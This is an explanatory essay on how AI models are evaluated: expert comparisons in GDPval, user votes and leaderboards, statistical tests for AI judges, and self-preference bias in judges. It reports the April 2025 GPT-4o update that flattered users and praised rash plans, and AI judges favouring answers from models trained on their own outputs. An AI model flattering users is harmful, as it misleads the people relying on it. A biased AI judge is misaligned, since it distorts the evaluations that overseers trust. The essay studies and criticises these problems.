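Experts can judge work that has no single right answer but does have professional standards. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI hired people with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks from 44 occupations. Other experts in the same occupation then read each request and its reference files, and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of which was by a human professional. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

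Each comparison took over an hour on average, and that time may matter as much as the expertise. An hour lets an accountant recalculate a spreadsheet rather than only check whether it looks professional. The time is also the main obstacle. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks. At an hour each, evaluating a single model takes 1,980 hours, or about a working year for one person.

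Even so, two experts agreed only 71% of the time, by a measure that gives half credit when one declares a tie and the other doesn't:

agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

H₁ and H₂ are the two experts' verdicts, scored 1 if the model's work was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the professional's was better. Two people choosing among the three verdicts at random would score 56%, so 71% is modest, and it can't be compared directly with agreement rates for two-way choices. A single expert's verdict on a single task is therefore weak evidence, and a published result should average over many experts and tasks.

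Removing the labels did not fully hide the source of each output. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes included its own name. An expert who favoured one of these models could therefore have recognised its work.

The overall win rate also combined different strengths. Claude was especially good at layout and formatting, and GPT-5 at following instructions and calculating correctly. Someone who wants reliable figures could reasonably prefer GPT-5 despite its lower win rate. The researchers could separate these qualities because the experts explained their choices, so other expert evaluations should collect reasons too.

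### Users: what votes measure

Users know what they wanted, but a vote records only whether they liked an answer when they read it, and some faults become apparent only later.

That was part of the problem with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user praised for a rash plan may well click the thumbs-up, and that vote won't reflect any harm that follows if they act on the plan.

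OpenAI's longer account shows how the other checks also failed. The company had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of its pre-release tests checked for it. Its expert testers weren't specifically looking for flattery either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI later said it had been wrong to trust the user trial over a few testers' doubts.

The testers' doubts were justified, but they would have been hard to act on because "slightly off" left unclear what was wrong and how serious it was. A test that counted how often the model praised bad plans would have provided a figure to weigh against the users' approval. OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

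Public voting sites have a different problem, because developers can choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of comparisons between them.

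Part of such a gain can be luck. Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model, and the limited number of votes gives each score a random error of about 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average. The researchers confirmed on the real site that entering several versions helps even when they are identical or nearly identical. If the versions differ, choosing the most popular is ordinary product development, but the published score will still be somewhat too high unless the company retests the winner with new votes.

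*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find answers, not how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences. "Persuasive" seems too narrow, since users can often tell whether a recipe or a translation suits them. But the criticism is fair for work that takes effort to verify, because few users will spend an hour checking a spreadsheet.

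### AI judges: when a model may replace a person

An AI judge can compare thousands of answers overnight. Researchers often justify using one by reporting how often it matches the majority of human raters. That figure is hard to interpret because individual raters don't always match the majority either. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that compares the judge with individual raters. The test needs at least three human raters and typically 50 to 100 items.

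The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the AI judge and that person agree with the remaining people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each judge the same 100 pairs of answers. They are unanimous on 60 pairs, and the AI judge disagrees with them on 12 of these. Ana is outvoted on 8 of the other 40 pairs, Ben on 12 and Carla on 20. The AI judge agrees with the majority on 5 of the pairs where Ana is outvoted, 8 of Ben's and 15 of Carla's.

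When Ana is left out, the judge beats her on the 5 pairs where it agreed with Ben and Carla and she did not. She beats the judge on the 12 pairs where it disagreed with all three people. The rest are ties, because either Ana and the judge made the same choice or Ben and Carla disagreed.

| Person left out | Judge agrees better with the others | Person agrees better with the others | Ties | Person's lead |
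|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 12 | 83 | 0.07 |
| Ben | 8 | 12 | 80 | 0.04 |
| Carla | 15 | 12 | 73 | −0.03 |

The judge doesn't have to beat a person outright, because it is much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues allow the person a lead of up to ε, which they set at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A t-test then checks whether the lead is reliably smaller than ε:

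t = (average lead − ε) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of pairs, and s is the standard deviation of their scores. A pair scores 1 if the person agrees better, −1 if the judge does and 0 for a tie. For Ana, s is 0.41. If she is an expert, t = (0.07 − 0.2) / 0.041 = −3.2. If her true lead were 0.2, a value that low would occur about once in a thousand times.

The last step counts how many people the judge "wins" against, after correcting for running several tests at once. With three people, the judge wins against one if the lowest of the three probabilities is below about 0.009, against two if the two lowest are below 0.018, and against all three if all are below 0.027. The judge passes if it wins against at least half the people.

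With the experts' margin of 0.2, this judge wins against all three and passes. With the crowdworkers' margin of 0.1, it wins only against Carla and fails. The judge and the labels are the same in both cases, so the result depends partly on how much agreement the developer will give up to avoid paying people.

The example also shows why this test can't detect a weakness that people share. Suppose that on ten of the unanimous pairs, all three people and the judge chose a confident but wrong answer. A better judge spots these errors and chooses the other answer, so it contradicts the unanimous vote on 22 pairs instead of 12. It loses to each person more often and no longer wins against any of them, even with a margin of 0.2, because the test uses the people's shared view as the standard.

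In 2025, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried. The exception was MT-Bench, the dataset closest to preference data, in which experts compare two chatbot conversations. GPT-4o matched the majority there 68% of the time but didn't win against any of the three experts. This may be partly because each item had labels from only about two experts.

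In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to projects where different people label different items, as is usual with preference data. Their test takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI judge's label, and checks that Krippendorff's alpha doesn't fall by more than a small margin, which by default lets disagreement grow by up to a tenth. They tried 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro versions, on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 35% of the 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. All of them passed on one set of restaurant reviews and none passed on a dataset about persuasion, so passing on one task doesn't guarantee passing on another.

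One dataset, in which the task was to name the objects in small photographs, had independent correct answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right. People were right 94% of the time on those photographs, which is very different from the reading experiment.

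Passing the test is weaker evidence for a judge when the human annotators barely agree with each other. Omar and colleagues found that a judge answering at random can pass if alpha among the human annotators is below 0.1, and they recommend an alpha of at least 0.2 before using the test. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below 0.2, though MultiPref reached 0.28.

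A judge can also pass overall without matching the views of every group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

### When the judge is related to the trainer

If a developer buys preferences from an AI model to train another model, and then uses the same AI to evaluate the result, the trained model is again being judged by its own labeller. In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, the student models imitated answers written by their judges. To get closer to preference training, the researchers also had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between pairs of answers, and trained students on those choices with DPO.

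The favouritism score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for imitation. If both judges are equally biased, each adds only about 2.6 points to its own student's win rate. That wouldn't explain a win rate of 70%, but it could change which of two closely matched methods wins. The result comes from one small student model and one pair of judges, and heavier training on AI preferences could produce a larger bias.

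Choosing a relative of the training model as the judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. These scores are all for imitation:

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Favouritism score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model from the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series by the same company | 2.8% |

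The second row is the most worrying in practice, because developers often don't disclose which other models' answers they used for training. Contractors who ask a chatbot which answer to choose can create the same kind of link without the developer knowing.

When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, they did about as well as guessing, so the favouritism didn't come from recognising them. The students did have recognisable habits, since a small classifier trained to tell which of three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time. Much of the favouritism depended on the answers' style and formatting. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%.

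Instructing a judge to avoid the bias did not help. On comparisons that humans had labelled, GPT-4 wrongly preferred its students' answers more often than it wrongly rejected them, by 17.8 points without such an instruction and 18.3 points with one. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval may have a similar bias. The grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with experts 66% of the time overall, close to the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other. It agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models often favour their own answers. Experts also agreed with each other less often about capable models, so some of the drop may come from the answers being closer in quality. OpenAI doesn't consider the grader a full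 substitute for experts.

Using AI judges from several companies is a sensible precaution. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value of AI work per unit of energy, used AI judges to compare models' work with experts' on GDPval tasks. In a consistency check, small models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on 72–77% of verdicts. Such a check can expose a bias in one company's model, but not one that all three models share. To detect a shared bias, the developer needs human experts or known answers on at least a sample of the tasks.

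### Matching the check to the claim

"People prefer the new model" is a claim about votes, and held-out evaluators are enough to test it. Developers usually want to say something stronger, and what they need to check depends on what they say:

| Claim | Suitable check | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right more often | Questions with known answers, kept out of training | Invented reasons for right answers, and questions without a key |
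| Its work meets professional standards | Blinded experts with time to check, who give reasons | What users want, and habits that a profession shares |
| Users like it | Votes from a broad range of users, with every tested version reported | Flattery, hidden errors and harm that appears later |
| It is good for users | Tests for specific faults such as flattery, and follow-up over weeks | Faults that nobody thought to test for |
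| It beats many earlier versions | An unrelated AI judge, tested against people on the same task | Errors that people and AI judges share |

A developer can't resolve a conflict between these checks by averaging their results. If users prefer a new medical chatbot but doctors find more errors in its answers, both results can be true. The developer can then say that users prefer the chatbot, but not that its advice has improved.
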